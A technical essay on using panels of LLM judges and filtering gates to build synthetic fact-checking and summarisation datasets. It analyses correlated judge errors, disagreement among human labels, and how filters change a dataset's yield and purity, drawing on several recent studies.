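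Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel contains. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction, and the majority label from 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent judges that would carry the same information is

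n = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the figure to 1.93. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Step-by-step reasoning made the judges' errors more alike.

The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best judge and an average of about 67.5% for all nine. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and the best judge 84.2%. A panel therefore protects against choosing a bad judge, but a developer with enough human labels to identify the best judge may do better using it alone. Voting can also amplify a bias, because when five of the nine judges share it, it affects the majority vote every time.

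Kohli's test probably counts some defensible readings as errors, because at least 80% of the annotators chose the same label for only 179 of the 1,000 pairs. Even on those 179 clearer pairs, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

Kohli stresses that unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. The same result is fairly encouraging for a gate. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right about 290 of them, so keeping only those pairs would have raised accuracy from 72.0% to 90.9% but discarded two thirds of the data. No voting rule could have caught the 29 pairs that all nine judges got wrong.

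### Three judges with a veto

*CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) used a strict panel of judges to filter a fact-checking dataset. GPT-5 wrote the claims from questions about large databases and their computed answers. The judges came from three other companies to avoid self-preference: Microsoft's Phi-4, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and Mistral Small. Each judge answered yes-or-no questions about whether the label was correct and whether the claim was self-contained. Claims labelled not-info got two more questions, including whether the wording revealed the database's structure. The prompt told judges to answer "no" when unsure, and any objection removed the claim.

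The gate discarded about 14% of the claims and left 53,368. Judges flagged 5.6% of all claims for wrong labels and 1.7% for missing context. They also flagged 11% of not-info claims for revealing the database's structure.

Theologitis and colleagues tested the panel on 150 human-labelled claims. Four were bad, and the panel caught all four. This is weak evidence, because a panel that catches only half of bad claims would still have a one in sixteen chance of catching all four. They don't report how many of the 146 good claims the panel rejected.

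None of the 150 claims had a wrong truth label. If even 2% of GPT-5's claims were wrongly labelled, a sample of that size would have only about a one-in-twenty chance of containing no mislabelled claims, so the 5.6% of claims the panel rejected are probably mostly false alarms. Theologitis and colleagues accept this loss, but the veto can also skew the dataset. If only one of the three judges consistently rejects a certain kind of claim, that kind disappears, whereas a majority vote would have kept it.

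The judges also had an advantage over most reference-free filters because they saw the computed answer to each question. But when that answer is wrong, the judges share the generator's error. Theologitis and colleagues give the example of a question about the oldest mayor of Seattle whose database query looks up Portland instead. GPT-5 would write a claim from the wrong answer, and all three judges would check the claim against the same answer.

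## Where filters and human raters disagree

A filter and a human rater can disagree because the filter is wrong, the human label is wrong, the item has two reasonable readings, or the filter and the rater follow different definitions of a good item. An agreement figure counts all four cases against the filter, but a better filter fixes only the first. The others require correcting the label, leaving the item out, or deciding which definition the dataset needs.

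### When the filter is wrong

In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four large models to list every unsupported detail in 1,265 summaries, to see which mistakes language models make as checkers. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 of 0.67. All four models are now old, but developers should still test for the kinds of mistakes they made.

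The team read 100 false alarms from each model and sorted them into five categories, which they illustrate with a text about a Japanese spacecraft. The text reports that the craft landed on an asteroid, later calls it "the Hayabusa2 probe", adds that it returned samples to Earth, and calls the mission a major achievement. The summary faithfully states that Japan's Hayabusa2 spacecraft landed, collected samples and has returned them to Earth.

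| Category | The model's complaint | Why it is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked information | The text doesn't mention the samples' return | It does |
| Missed deduction | The text doesn't identify Hayabusa2 as Japanese | The Japanese spacecraft and the probe are the same craft |
| Omission | The summary leaves out that the mission was a major achievement | A summary may leave things out |
| Overly literal reading | The text has "probe", not "spacecraft" | Both words fit |
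| Invented problem | "Has returned" implies that the landing was recent | It doesn't |

The models' most common mistakes were missing deductions and objecting to omissions. The objections to omissions are surprising, because the prompt told the models to check only what the summary asserts. This mistake would be a serious problem in a gate for single claims, since a one-sentence claim always leaves something out. A developer could require the judge to quote the words it objects to, and ignore any objection whose quotation doesn't appear in the claim.

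Most of the errors the models missed were details that are true but absent from the source, such as the asteroid's correct name, Ryugu. For GPT-4o, these made up 102 of the 150 missed errors that the team examined. To test whether GPT-4o missed these details because they were true, annotators replaced them with false ones of the same kind, such as another British city for London. GPT-4o then caught 88.1% of the replacements. A second run on the original details might have caught a few of them, but hardly that many.

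The model evidently relied on information from its training as well as the source. These misses do little harm if a developer only wants true text. They do more harm in a fact-checking dataset, because claims labelled "supports" without supporting evidence train a model to predict labels without using the evidence.

### When the human label is wrong

The same project also found many mistakes in human labels. Its summaries came from an older dataset, DeFacto, whose annotators had labelled 500 of them as consistent with their sources. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had GPT-4o list as many errors in these summaries as it could find, then checked the list and confirmed errors in 128 of the 500. Tested against the original labels, a perfect filter would have appeared to wrongly reject about a quarter of the summaries labelled consistent.

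Raters may also be systematically lenient, according to Zhang, Feng and Zhou's *Averaging Bias* (2026). Under the usual rule, a summary is faithful only if every sentence in it is. But most datasets have just one human label for the whole summary, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that raters pass summaries that are mostly right. If one sentence out of three is unfaithful, the minimum of the sentence scores is 0 but the mean is 0.67.

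Five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters judged each sentence separately. Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the human label for the whole summary correlated better with the minimum or the mean of the sentence verdicts.

If the raters were strict and the judges perfect, the minimum would equal the human label every time, and the correlation would be 1. The mean would do slightly worse. For summaries of *M* sentences, each faithful with probability *p* independently of the others, its correlation *r* with the human label follows from

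r² = *M* × p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1)).

With three sentences and *p* = 0.9, *r* is about 0.95. Zhang and colleagues prove that the minimum outperforms the mean as long as the judges' error rate stays below a threshold that depends on the dataset. If the mean does at least as well as the minimum when the error rate is below that threshold, the raters can't have been applying the strict rule.

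The correlations in the next table are for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B. The last two columns concern summaries labeled "faithful" but in which all five judges flagged at least one sentence.

| Dataset | Minimum | Mean | Judges for which the mean did better | Share of passed summaries flagged | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
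| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The mean did better in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Manual review confirmed 61 of the 78 flagged sentences. One summary that raters had passed said Barcelona was six points ahead, but according to the article, the team was six games away from the title.

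Many of the gaps between mean and minimum are small, but small gaps can occur even when many labels are lenient. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues on data resembling AggreFact-CNN, the gap was only 0.03 when 60% of the labels followed a lenient rule. The correlations therefore don't reliably show how common the bias is.

### How much of it is averaging?

Human raters do make errors, but the evidence that they average is weaker than it appears from the table. HaluEval, which has the largest gap, contains no human ratings of faithfulness. Its "faithful" items are reference summaries that its creators assumed to be correct, and ChatGPT wrote the unfaithful ones on request.

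The other dataset with a consistent result, AggreFact-Other, consists largely of answers to questions, which the sentence splitter often cut into fragments. When Zhang and colleagues labelled 25 of its texts by hand, they excluded 54% of the sentences as unclear or incomplete. Only 4% of the texts mixed faithful and unfaithful sentences, compared with 47% by the judges' labels. The mean and minimum differ only for mixed texts, so judge errors may have produced much of the gap between them. Zhang and colleagues think the judges were right more often than this comparison implies.

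The measurements depend on the judges, whose accuracy is also uncertain. On AggreFact-CNN, the proof requires the judges' error rates to be below 17.5%, and the estimated rates are 12% to 16%. According to the paper, the confidence intervals also lie below the threshold, but the upper limits in its appendix are 22% to 26%.

The proof also assumes that judges wrongly flag good sentences as often as they wrongly pass bad ones, but the judges' prompt was to label a sentence unfaithful when in doubt. False alarms lower the minimum far more than the mean. If a judge had an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each good sentence, 57% of perfectly faithful eight-sentence summaries would get a minimum score of 0.

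The manual review was small, and the authors did it themselves. They hid the judges' verdicts, but the reviewer labeled only sentences that all five judges had flagged, so the verdicts were easy to infer. The reviewer confirmed 5 of 10 flags for DiverSumm, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. At least three of those five errors are boilerplate that a rater might reasonably ignore, such as a notice that a report "will be updated as events warrant".

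A rater who overlooks an error gives the same label as one who notices it and forgives it. In part of AggreFact-CNN, annotators marked individual errors, and any marked error failed the summary. Those annotators couldn't average an error against the rest of the summary, so any errors in the summaries they passed must be ones they missed or didn't regard as errors. Labelling sentence by sentence should help whether raters overlook errors or forgive them.

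It won't remove the problem entirely. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 10,000 summary sentences that people had labelled individually, using a language model to split each sentence into about five smaller claims. The mean again did better, in all ten comparisons. The five judges unanimously flagged a smaller claim in 13.9% of the passed sentences in one dataset and 9.8% in the other. Some of the errors are easy to miss, such as a reference to Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386. But manual review confirmed only 9 of 20 sampled cases, so checking the smaller claims also produced many false alarms.

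### When the item is ambiguous

An item can also have more than one defensible label. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the source describes a backlash against a chemical plant in 2007 and the plant's later move. The summary attributes the move to "pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports this sentence if the date refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the move. Peisakhovsky and colleagues dropped 181 of their 1,586 summaries because they couldn't settle similar questions, such as whether an accident that put people in hospital was "serious".

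Researchers call such differences *human label variation*. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) prefers this term to "disagreement", which suggests that only one side can be right.

In fact-checking datasets, the boundary between refutes and not-info is particularly difficult. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) gives an example of a sentence pair labelled by 100 people. The premise describes traditional boats "guided by their experienced pilots", and the hypothesis is that these boats lack experienced pilots. Of the 100 people, 48 chose contradiction, 45 neutral and 7 entailment. Readers who take the premise as a general description of the boats will see a contradiction. Others will point out that boats can have experienced pilots and still need more.

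Some of this variation is carelessness. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate mistakes from genuine disagreement by having four annotators label 500 pairs and explain each label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense. A label counted as an error if everyone who had chosen it now rejected their own explanation.

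In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral, one chose contradiction and one chose entailment. The annotators who chose contradiction and entailment later rejected their own explanations, which leaves neutral as the only label. Yet the annotator who chose entailment and one of the two who chose neutral found the argument for contradiction convincing.

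By this definition, 37.6% of the pairs had at least one wrong label. Removing the explanations that their own writers rejected raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and left an average of 1.5 different labels per pair. These rates are higher than a developer should expect elsewhere, because the pairs came from a collection chosen for low agreement.

### More raters and more context

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, built that collection by obtaining 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs on which only three of five annotators had agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of the pairs from one source dataset and 32% from the other. For example, three of five annotators had thought that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. Extra raters can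 therefore correct a majority that arose by chance, but ambiguous pairs stayed divided, including one that split exactly 50 to 50.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, analysed 496 sentence pairs with an average of 39 ratings each and found a substantial second cluster of opinion in 20% of them.

In a test of whether context helps, raters disagreed more as they saw more of it. Most people thought boating may or may not involve picnicking. After reading a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, a larger group saw a contradiction between the two and a smaller group stayed neutral. Part of the effect may be fatigue from reading longer passages. Context can still help a rater work out who "she" is, but it also gives raters more information to interpret differently.

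Raters are often confident even when they disagree. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five annotators label 225 pairs and rate their confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 when all five agreed and still 4.67 when they split three to two. A rater asked to mark doubtful items will therefore miss many ambiguous ones. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that some raters were consistently stricter than others in the judgements that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected, so a dataset with a single rater will reflect how strict that person is.

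Automatic signs of ambiguity are also weak. Choi found that words such as "not", "most" and "only" explain just a few percent of the variation in disagreement. The probabilities from Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's NLI models poorly matched the spread of human opinion. Riedler and colleagues tested newer models, whose uncertainty tracked human uncertainty only weakly.

### When the definitions differ

A filter and a human rater can disagree without either making a mistake if they have different rules about outside knowledge. One article in Ding and colleagues' dataset reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket, and a summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Golf fans know that the Masters winner gets a green jacket. A rater who allows such knowledge will pass the summary's claim, while a filter that accepts only what the source supports should reject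 it.

Ding and colleagues created a separate class for sentences that follow from the source only with the help of outside knowledge, and annotators had to cite a reliable web page for each one. About 9% of the 2,044 sentences were in this class. GPT-5 labelled most sentences in this class as faithful even though it was given the definitions, so a judge may apply a more lenient rule than its prompt specifies.

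FaithBench (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), the dataset behind Tamber and colleagues' FaithJudge, has two grades between faithful and unfaithful. A true but unsupported addition is benign if a reader would accept or welcome it, and a passage is questionable if people may disagree about it. Each summary gets the worst grade of any passage in it. The following table, calculated from the FaithBench figures, shows the share of summaries that a perfect gate would pass under three definitions.

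| Summaries by | Only fully consistent | Benign additions allowed | Questionable passages allowed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 48% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16% | 38% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 15% | 21% | 31% |

The shares are low because FaithBench consists of deliberately difficult cases. Under the strictest definition, Claude looks hardly better than the much weaker Mistral. When benign additions count as acceptable, its yield is almost twice as high.

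Annotators find the intermediate grades hard to apply consistently. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.748 for "consistent" against "unwanted" summaries, but 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate class and "benign" counted as "consistent". Both figures overstate independent agreement because the annotators had already discussed their differences. When they worked independently, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

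Ding and colleagues' stricter definitions should help, though their corrections to FaithBench are debatable. In one source, Turkey insists that a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which a summary changes to Syrian airspace. FaithBench's annotators all labelled this an unwanted error. Ding and colleagues relabelled it as ambiguous because of "its", but the natural reading is Turkey's airspace, so the original label seems right.

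### What an agreement figure can establish

Suppose that 10% of the human labels in a two-label test are wrong, and that a filter is right about 95% of the items, with errors unrelated to the raters'. The two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86.

If 10% of the human labels are wrong, a perfect filter will agree with only 90% of them. A filter that agrees with 95% must share some of the raters' errors. Zhang and colleagues warn that once agreement approaches the accuracy of the labels, a higher score may mean that the filter imitates the raters better, not that it checks the text better. Kappa doesn't solve this, because it adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each label is used, but not for wrong labels.

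Ambiguous items also limit how often a filter can agree with human raters. On the boat pilots example, any verdict can match at most 48 of the 100 raters. Nie and colleagues found that 2020 models were almost perfect on pairs with high human agreement and barely better than guessing on pairs with low agreement. Average accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many low-agreement pairs the sample contains.

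Agreement between a filter and human raters is most informative on items that several people independently labeled the same way, and a developer should report it separately for those items. Someone who doesn't know which verdict came from the filter should review the remaining disagreements. They should also review some items on which filter and rater agreed, because reviewing only the disagreements, as Seo and colleagues did, can't reveal errors that the two share.

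### When to be stricter than the rater

A filter stricter than the human rater makes sense when a later user will treat the label as the truth, as in a test set, and the generator can easily replace what the filter discards. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 had access to relevant web pages and accepted only sentences with explicit support in the source. It could accept over 60% of sentences, and fewer than 4% of those it accepted were unfaithful. Prompting also affects strictness. Peisakhovsky and colleagues' models caught more bad summaries, but also raised more false alarms, when they had to list every error than when they gave a yes-or-no verdict.

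A strict filter is a poor choice where readers welcome accurate background, as in explanatory text, because it discards the additions that make the text useful.

Requiring stronger support from the source doesn't help with refutes and not-info claims, because neither kind should have any support. A strict gate has to reject claims near the boundary between the two, such as the one about the boat pilots, whichever label the generator intended. The obvious way to do that is to set a high threshold on the NLI model's probability for the intended label. Those probabilities track human disagreement poorly, so the developer should first test the threshold on a few hundred claims that several people have labelled.

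## What a gate does to a dataset

Three numbers determine what remains in a dataset after a gate filters it: *g*, the share of generated items that are good; *a*, the share of good items that pass; and *b*, the share of bad items that pass.

yield = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*

purity = *g* × *a* / yield

### Purity depends on the generator

Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 generated claims are good, and filter A passes 90% of the good claims and 30% of the bad ones. (The figures for filters A and B are invented.) Filter A then passes 7,200 good claims and 600 bad ones, so the yield is 78% and the purity is 92.3%.

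The ratio of good to bad claims gives the same answer faster, because a filter multiplies it by *a*/*b*. Filter A multiplies the starting ratio of 4 to 1 by 0.9/0.3 = 3, which gives 12 to 1. The next table applies the same filter to 10,000 claims from a worse generator and from a better one.

| Good before filtering | Purity after filtering | Good claims discarded | Bad claims discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
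| 50% | 75.0% | 500 | 3,500 |
| 80% | 92.3% | 800 | 1,400 |
| 95% | 98.3% | 950 | 350 |

When more than 87.5% of the claims are good, filter A discards more good claims than bad ones. Filtering can still be worthwhile, but a better generator leaves fewer bad claims for a gate to remove.

### Where to put the threshold

Raising a gate's threshold lowers the pass rates for both good and bad items, but if the score is useful, the rate for bad items falls faster. The middle row below shows filter A, and the other two rows show what a lower and a higher threshold might do to the same 10,000 claims.

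| Threshold | Good claims passed | Bad claims passed | Purity | Claims to generate for 7,200 good ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 60% | 86.6% | 9,278 |
| Middle | 90% | 30% | 92.3% | 10,000 |
| High | 60% | 8% | 96.8% | 15,000 |

The 5,000 extra claims generated to offset the high threshold's losses restore the number of claims but not the kinds that were lost, so the high threshold has a drawback even when claims are easy to generate. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025), which describes a method for generating training prompts, reports that a single threshold changed the mix of topics because score distributions differed by topic. A separate threshold for each topic preserves the mix, but it also lets through more bad items in topics where low scores reflect poor quality.

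### What a second filter adds

Filter B passes 85% of good claims and 40% of bad ones. A developer who runs it on the claims that passed filter A could get either of these results:

| | Good claims | Bad claims | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A alone | 7,200 | 600 | 92.3% |
| A then B, with independent errors | 6,120 | 240 | 96.2% |
| A then B, where B passes every bad claim that A passed | 6,120 | 600 | 91.1% |

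In the last row, the second filter has made the dataset smaller and worse. Filter B's overall pass rates are the same in both cases, so testing each filter separately can't show which result to expect. The result depends on how many of the bad claims that passed A also pass B. If B passes 85% of the remaining good claims, it raises purity only if it passes fewer than 85% of the remaining bad ones. When both filters fail to recognise the same errors as the generator, B may well pass more than that.

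### Auditing passed and rejected claims

A developer doesn't know *g*, *a* or *b* and needs people to label some passed and some rejected claims to estimate them. Suppose that people label 200 random claims that passed filter A and 200 random claims that it rejected:

| | Good in the sample | Claims in the dataset | Estimated good | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 185 of 200 | 7,800 | 7,215 | 585 |
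| Rejected | 73 of 200 | 2,200 | 803 | 1,397 |

The gate passes an estimated 90% of good claims (7,215 / 8,018) and 30% of bad ones (585 / 1,982). These estimates scale the sample counts up to the whole dataset, because rejected claims make up half the sample but only 22% of the dataset. Dividing the raw counts would understate both rates, giving 72% (185 / 258) and 11% (15 / 142).

With these 400 labels, the 95% confidence interval for purity runs from 88% to 95%. The pass rate of bad claims is much less certain, with an interval of 20% to 41%, because it depends heavily on the 15 bad claims in the passed sample. Labelling more passed claims would narrow this second interval most.

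Deliberately damaged text is a cheaper substitute for some human labels. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) used language models to degrade the meaning of real texts, then used the results to rank evaluation metrics. For multilingual question answering, these rankings correlated with rankings based on human judgements at above 0.9. This method helps a developer choose between filters, but it doesn't measure how often they pass the errors a generator makes on its own.

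### Correcting for an imperfect gate

Once a developer knows *a* and *b*, the yield of a new batch shows how good the batch was before filtering. Rearranging the formula for yield gives

*g* = (yield − *b*) / (*a* − *b*).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for LLM judges in the same way. The main example in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a judge with the same pass rates as filter A. If filter A passes 60% of a new batch, then (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50% of the batch was good, and the purity of what passed is 75%. Filter A's raw pass rate overstates the share of good items when that share is below 75% and understates it when the share is above 75%.

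The estimate has a variance of approximately

[yield × (1 − yield) / *n* + *g*² × *a*(1 − *a*) / *m*₁ + (1 − *g*)² × *b*(1 − *b*) / *m*₀] / (*a* − *b*)²,

where *n* is the size of the batch and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of good and bad items that people labelled to measure the pass rates. A bigger batch shrinks only the first term. With 100 good and 100 bad labelled items, Lee and colleagues' slightly adjusted version of this formula gives an interval from about 41% to 59% for the new batch, however large it is. They recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, about ten items of each kind, and then concentrating on whichever kind adds more to the uncertainty. Here that is the bad items.

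The correction works only if the pass rates are the same for the new batch as for the labelled sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a GPT-5.4 classifier that labelled pairs of reviewers' comments as similar or dissimilar. The classifier correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers assumed that these rates held for all 65,704 pairs. They allowed for the small sample by recalculating the result 10,000 times with randomly varied rates. That was sensible, because three errors in 94 are consistent with a true error rate from 1% to 9%. But recalculating the result this way doesn't show whether the rates differ between kinds of pair.

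*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the assumption can fail. Two judges marked answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to multiple-choice questions. The table gives *a* − *b*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one.

| Subject | Judge | On Gemma's answers | On Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
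| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. When Fiedler used pass rates from one model to correct the scores of both, one comparison put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. The correction divides by *a* − *b*, which is small for a weak judge, so it magnifies any error in the pass rates and can make the scores less accurate than if they were left uncorrected.

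Fiedler had better results with PPI++. This method starts with the share of good items among those that people labelled in the new batch, then adjusts it based on the difference between the judge's yield on the whole batch and its yield on the labelled items. In simulations, its confidence intervals stayed reliable even with weak judges. Every generator needs its own labels, but a developer who changes the generator should be collecting those anyway.

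### Two audits of real filters

Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, noticed that some questions in their test sets, based on two technical manuals, were incomplete or made no sense out of context. They had Llama 3.1 70B rate each question-answer pair from 1 to 10 and kept only those rated 10. This cut one set from 425 pairs to 313 and the other from 2,269 to 1,554. Judges' scores often bunch near the top of the scale, so a lower threshold might have removed very little.

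Human experts found 24 ill-formed pairs in a sample of 100, and the filter had removed about 71% of them, presumably 17. With so few ill-formed pairs, the filter's true removal rate for such pairs could be anywhere from 51% to 85%.

Bhushan and colleagues don't report how many valid pairs the filter removed, but we can estimate the number roughly from their other figures. The filter discarded 26% of one test set and 32% of the other, or about 29 of every 100 pairs in an equal mix. If 17 of those 29 were ill-formed and 12 were valid, the filter would have kept 84% of the valid pairs and raised their share of the dataset from 76% to about 90%. That would be a good result for a single prompt.

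In *Linguistic Nepotism*, Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2026) checked citations with an LLM panel followed by an NLI model. OpenAI's o3 wrote short reports in which each statement cited a document. Three LLM judges from different companies then picked the document that best supported each statement, and a statement passed if at least two picked the document it cited. An mDeBERTa model then checked whether that document entailed the statement. The panel kept 90.35% and the NLI model kept 96.12%, leaving 792 statements.

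A judge that has to pick the *best* document will pick one even if none supports the statement, but the NLI model can catch such cases. The NLI model rejected only about 4% of statements, compared with 41% in MultiSynFact, probably in part because o3 writes far better than Mistral 7B.

Ki and colleagues had people rate how well the document supported each of 60 statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 30 statements that passed both filters averaged 4.15, and the 30 that failed at least one averaged 2.49. The gap is large, but these averages can't tell us what share of all statements pass the filters or what share of the passing statements are well supported. An average of 2.49 is also high enough that some of the rejected statements were probably fine.

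### Gates tied to the source passage

A faithfulness gate should check each item against the passage that produced it, but many pipelines don't record which passage that was. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests how much this matters on FaithDial, a set of dialogue responses labelled for faithfulness. In the paper's gate, a judge checks the response's claims against the exact source passage. The paper compares this with the same check against a passage found afterwards by search, and with a *reward gate*, which scores general quality without seeing any source. The table shows F1 for three sizes of Qwen judge. The last row is CheckEval, an existing checklist method, with the exact passage and a different threshold.

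| Gate | 14B judge | 27B judge | 35B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact source passage | 0.494 | 0.594 | 0.614 |
| Passage found by search | 0.514 | 0.573 | 0.590 |
| Reward gate | 0.291 | 0.185 | 0.184 |
| CheckEval, exact passage | 0.568 | 0.686 | 0.672 |

The two larger judges did about two points better with the exact passage, while the smallest did slightly better with search. The smallest judge's result is odd and may be noise, since CheckEval did better with the exact passage at every size. CheckEval also beat the team's own gate at every size, a result reported only in the appendix.

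The reward gate does not work for this purpose. It passed 45% of faithful responses with the smallest judge and 14% with the largest, so a larger judge made the gate stricter but no better at recognising faithfulness.

The team's gate with the largest judge had an F1 of only 0.614, partly because FaithDial contains few faithful responses. Another gate in the experiment passed 98% of the faithful responses, but only 29% of what it passed was faithful, so at most 30% of all the responses can be faithful. The gate with the largest judge had a purity of 59% and passed 64% of the faithful responses, which means it passed at most 19% of the unfaithful ones. With the same pass rates on a dataset that is 80% faithful, its purity would be at least 93%.

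### Do the two gates catch different faults?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues then ran the source gate and the reward gate on about 24,000 question-answer pairs that three small Qwen models had generated from contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. They measured how much the rejections overlapped with the Jaccard index, the number of pairs that both gates rejected divided by the number that at least one rejected. The index was between 0.23 and 0.32, and they conclude that the gates catch different faults and that both are needed.

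The Jaccard index is low, but in every combination of generator and judge, the gates agreed on rejections more often than chance would predict. With the 8-billion-parameter generator and the largest judge, the source gate rejected 26.3% of pairs, the reward gate rejected 54.4%, and 17.8% were rejected by both. If the gates' decisions had been unrelated, both would have rejected 0.263 × 0.544 = 14.3% of pairs, and the index would have been 0.22 instead of the measured 0.28.

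The index also counts good and bad pairs alike. A worthless gate that rejected half the dataset at random would still overlap very little with the source gate.

Planted faults are better evidence, and the team put four kinds into about a fifth of the pairs. For the two larger generators, the gates together caught 82% to 90% of answers that contradicted the source or belonged to the wrong subject, but only 28% to 42% of badly written instructions. A third gate aimed at the instructions would probably add more than another check on the answers.

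For the smallest generator, the gates caught only 20% to 30% of the planted contradictions. The generator may have failed to write many of them in the first place, which reading a few raw items would reveal.

### Repairing rejected items

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to repair rejected pairs instead of discarding them. If a pair failed the source gate badly, the pipeline first tried a stricter prompt that allowed only information from the passage. If it failed narrowly, the pipeline regenerated it at three temperatures, in case the error was due to chance. A pair that failed the reward gate got one rewrite based on the judge's criticism. These repairs raised the number of accepted pairs across the three generators by 42%, from 14,047 to 19,940.

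A simpler pipeline wrote a new answer to the same prompt up to five times. Its pass rate with the largest generator was 72.2%, compared with 88.5% for repair.

Every retry also gives a bad item another chance to pass. Suppose that a generator always misreads a certain passage and that each wrong version has an independent 30% chance of passing. With one attempt and up to five retries, the chance that a wrong version passes is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Rewriting an answer in response to the judge's criticism carries a similar risk, since the new version may pass without being better.

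The paper's answer to this worry is that the repair pipeline rejected 89.3% of planted faults, while simple retrying rejected 48.7%. But these figures don't fit the pass rates. The repair pipeline supposedly also rejected 29.3% of the other pairs, and with faults in a fifth of the pairs, total rejections would be

0.2 × 89.3% + 0.8 × 29.3% = 41%.

Its final rejection rate was only 11.5%. The 41% is close to the 42% that the gates rejected before any repair. The same calculation for simple retrying gives 27%, close to its final rejection rate of 28%. The paper therefore seems to compare one pipeline before repair with the other after retries. It remains unknown how many planted faults survived repair.

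### The training gain shrinks as the generator improves

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version of the data and tested it on 1,400 new instructions. They scored the outputs with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap.

| Generator | Unfiltered | Both gates | Both gates and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.523 | 0.539 | 0.538 |
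| 4 billion | 0.558 | 0.561 | 0.560 |
| 8 billion | 0.573 | 0.576 | 0.559 |

Filtering with both gates added 0.016 for the smallest generator and 0.003 for the other two. Replacing the smallest generator with the largest added 0.051 without any filtering. These training sets had about 3,000 examples each, so the comparison mostly reflects data quality rather than quantity.

The gain for the smallest generator is fairly convincing, because each gate alone produced nearly the same improvement. The gains of 0.003 are small enough to be noise, as the team acknowledges. Repaired data from the largest generator did worse than unfiltered data by 0.015. A higher yield doesn't help if the recovered examples are less useful for training than the ones the model already had. The drop could also be chance, but it is as large as the best gain in the table.

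### How many bad examples can training tolerate?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analysed the question mathematically. In their model, a generator assigns one of two equally common labels to each example, and a gate passes correct labels at rate *a* and wrong ones at rate *b*, whichever label is involved. They prove that with unlimited data, a classifier trained on what passes becomes perfect if the generator's error rate is below

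*a* / (*a* + *b*)

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if it is above. This is the same as requiring a purity above 50%. With filter A the generator could be wrong up to 75% of the time, and with no filter up to 50%. So by this theorem, a generator with 20% errors needs no gate.

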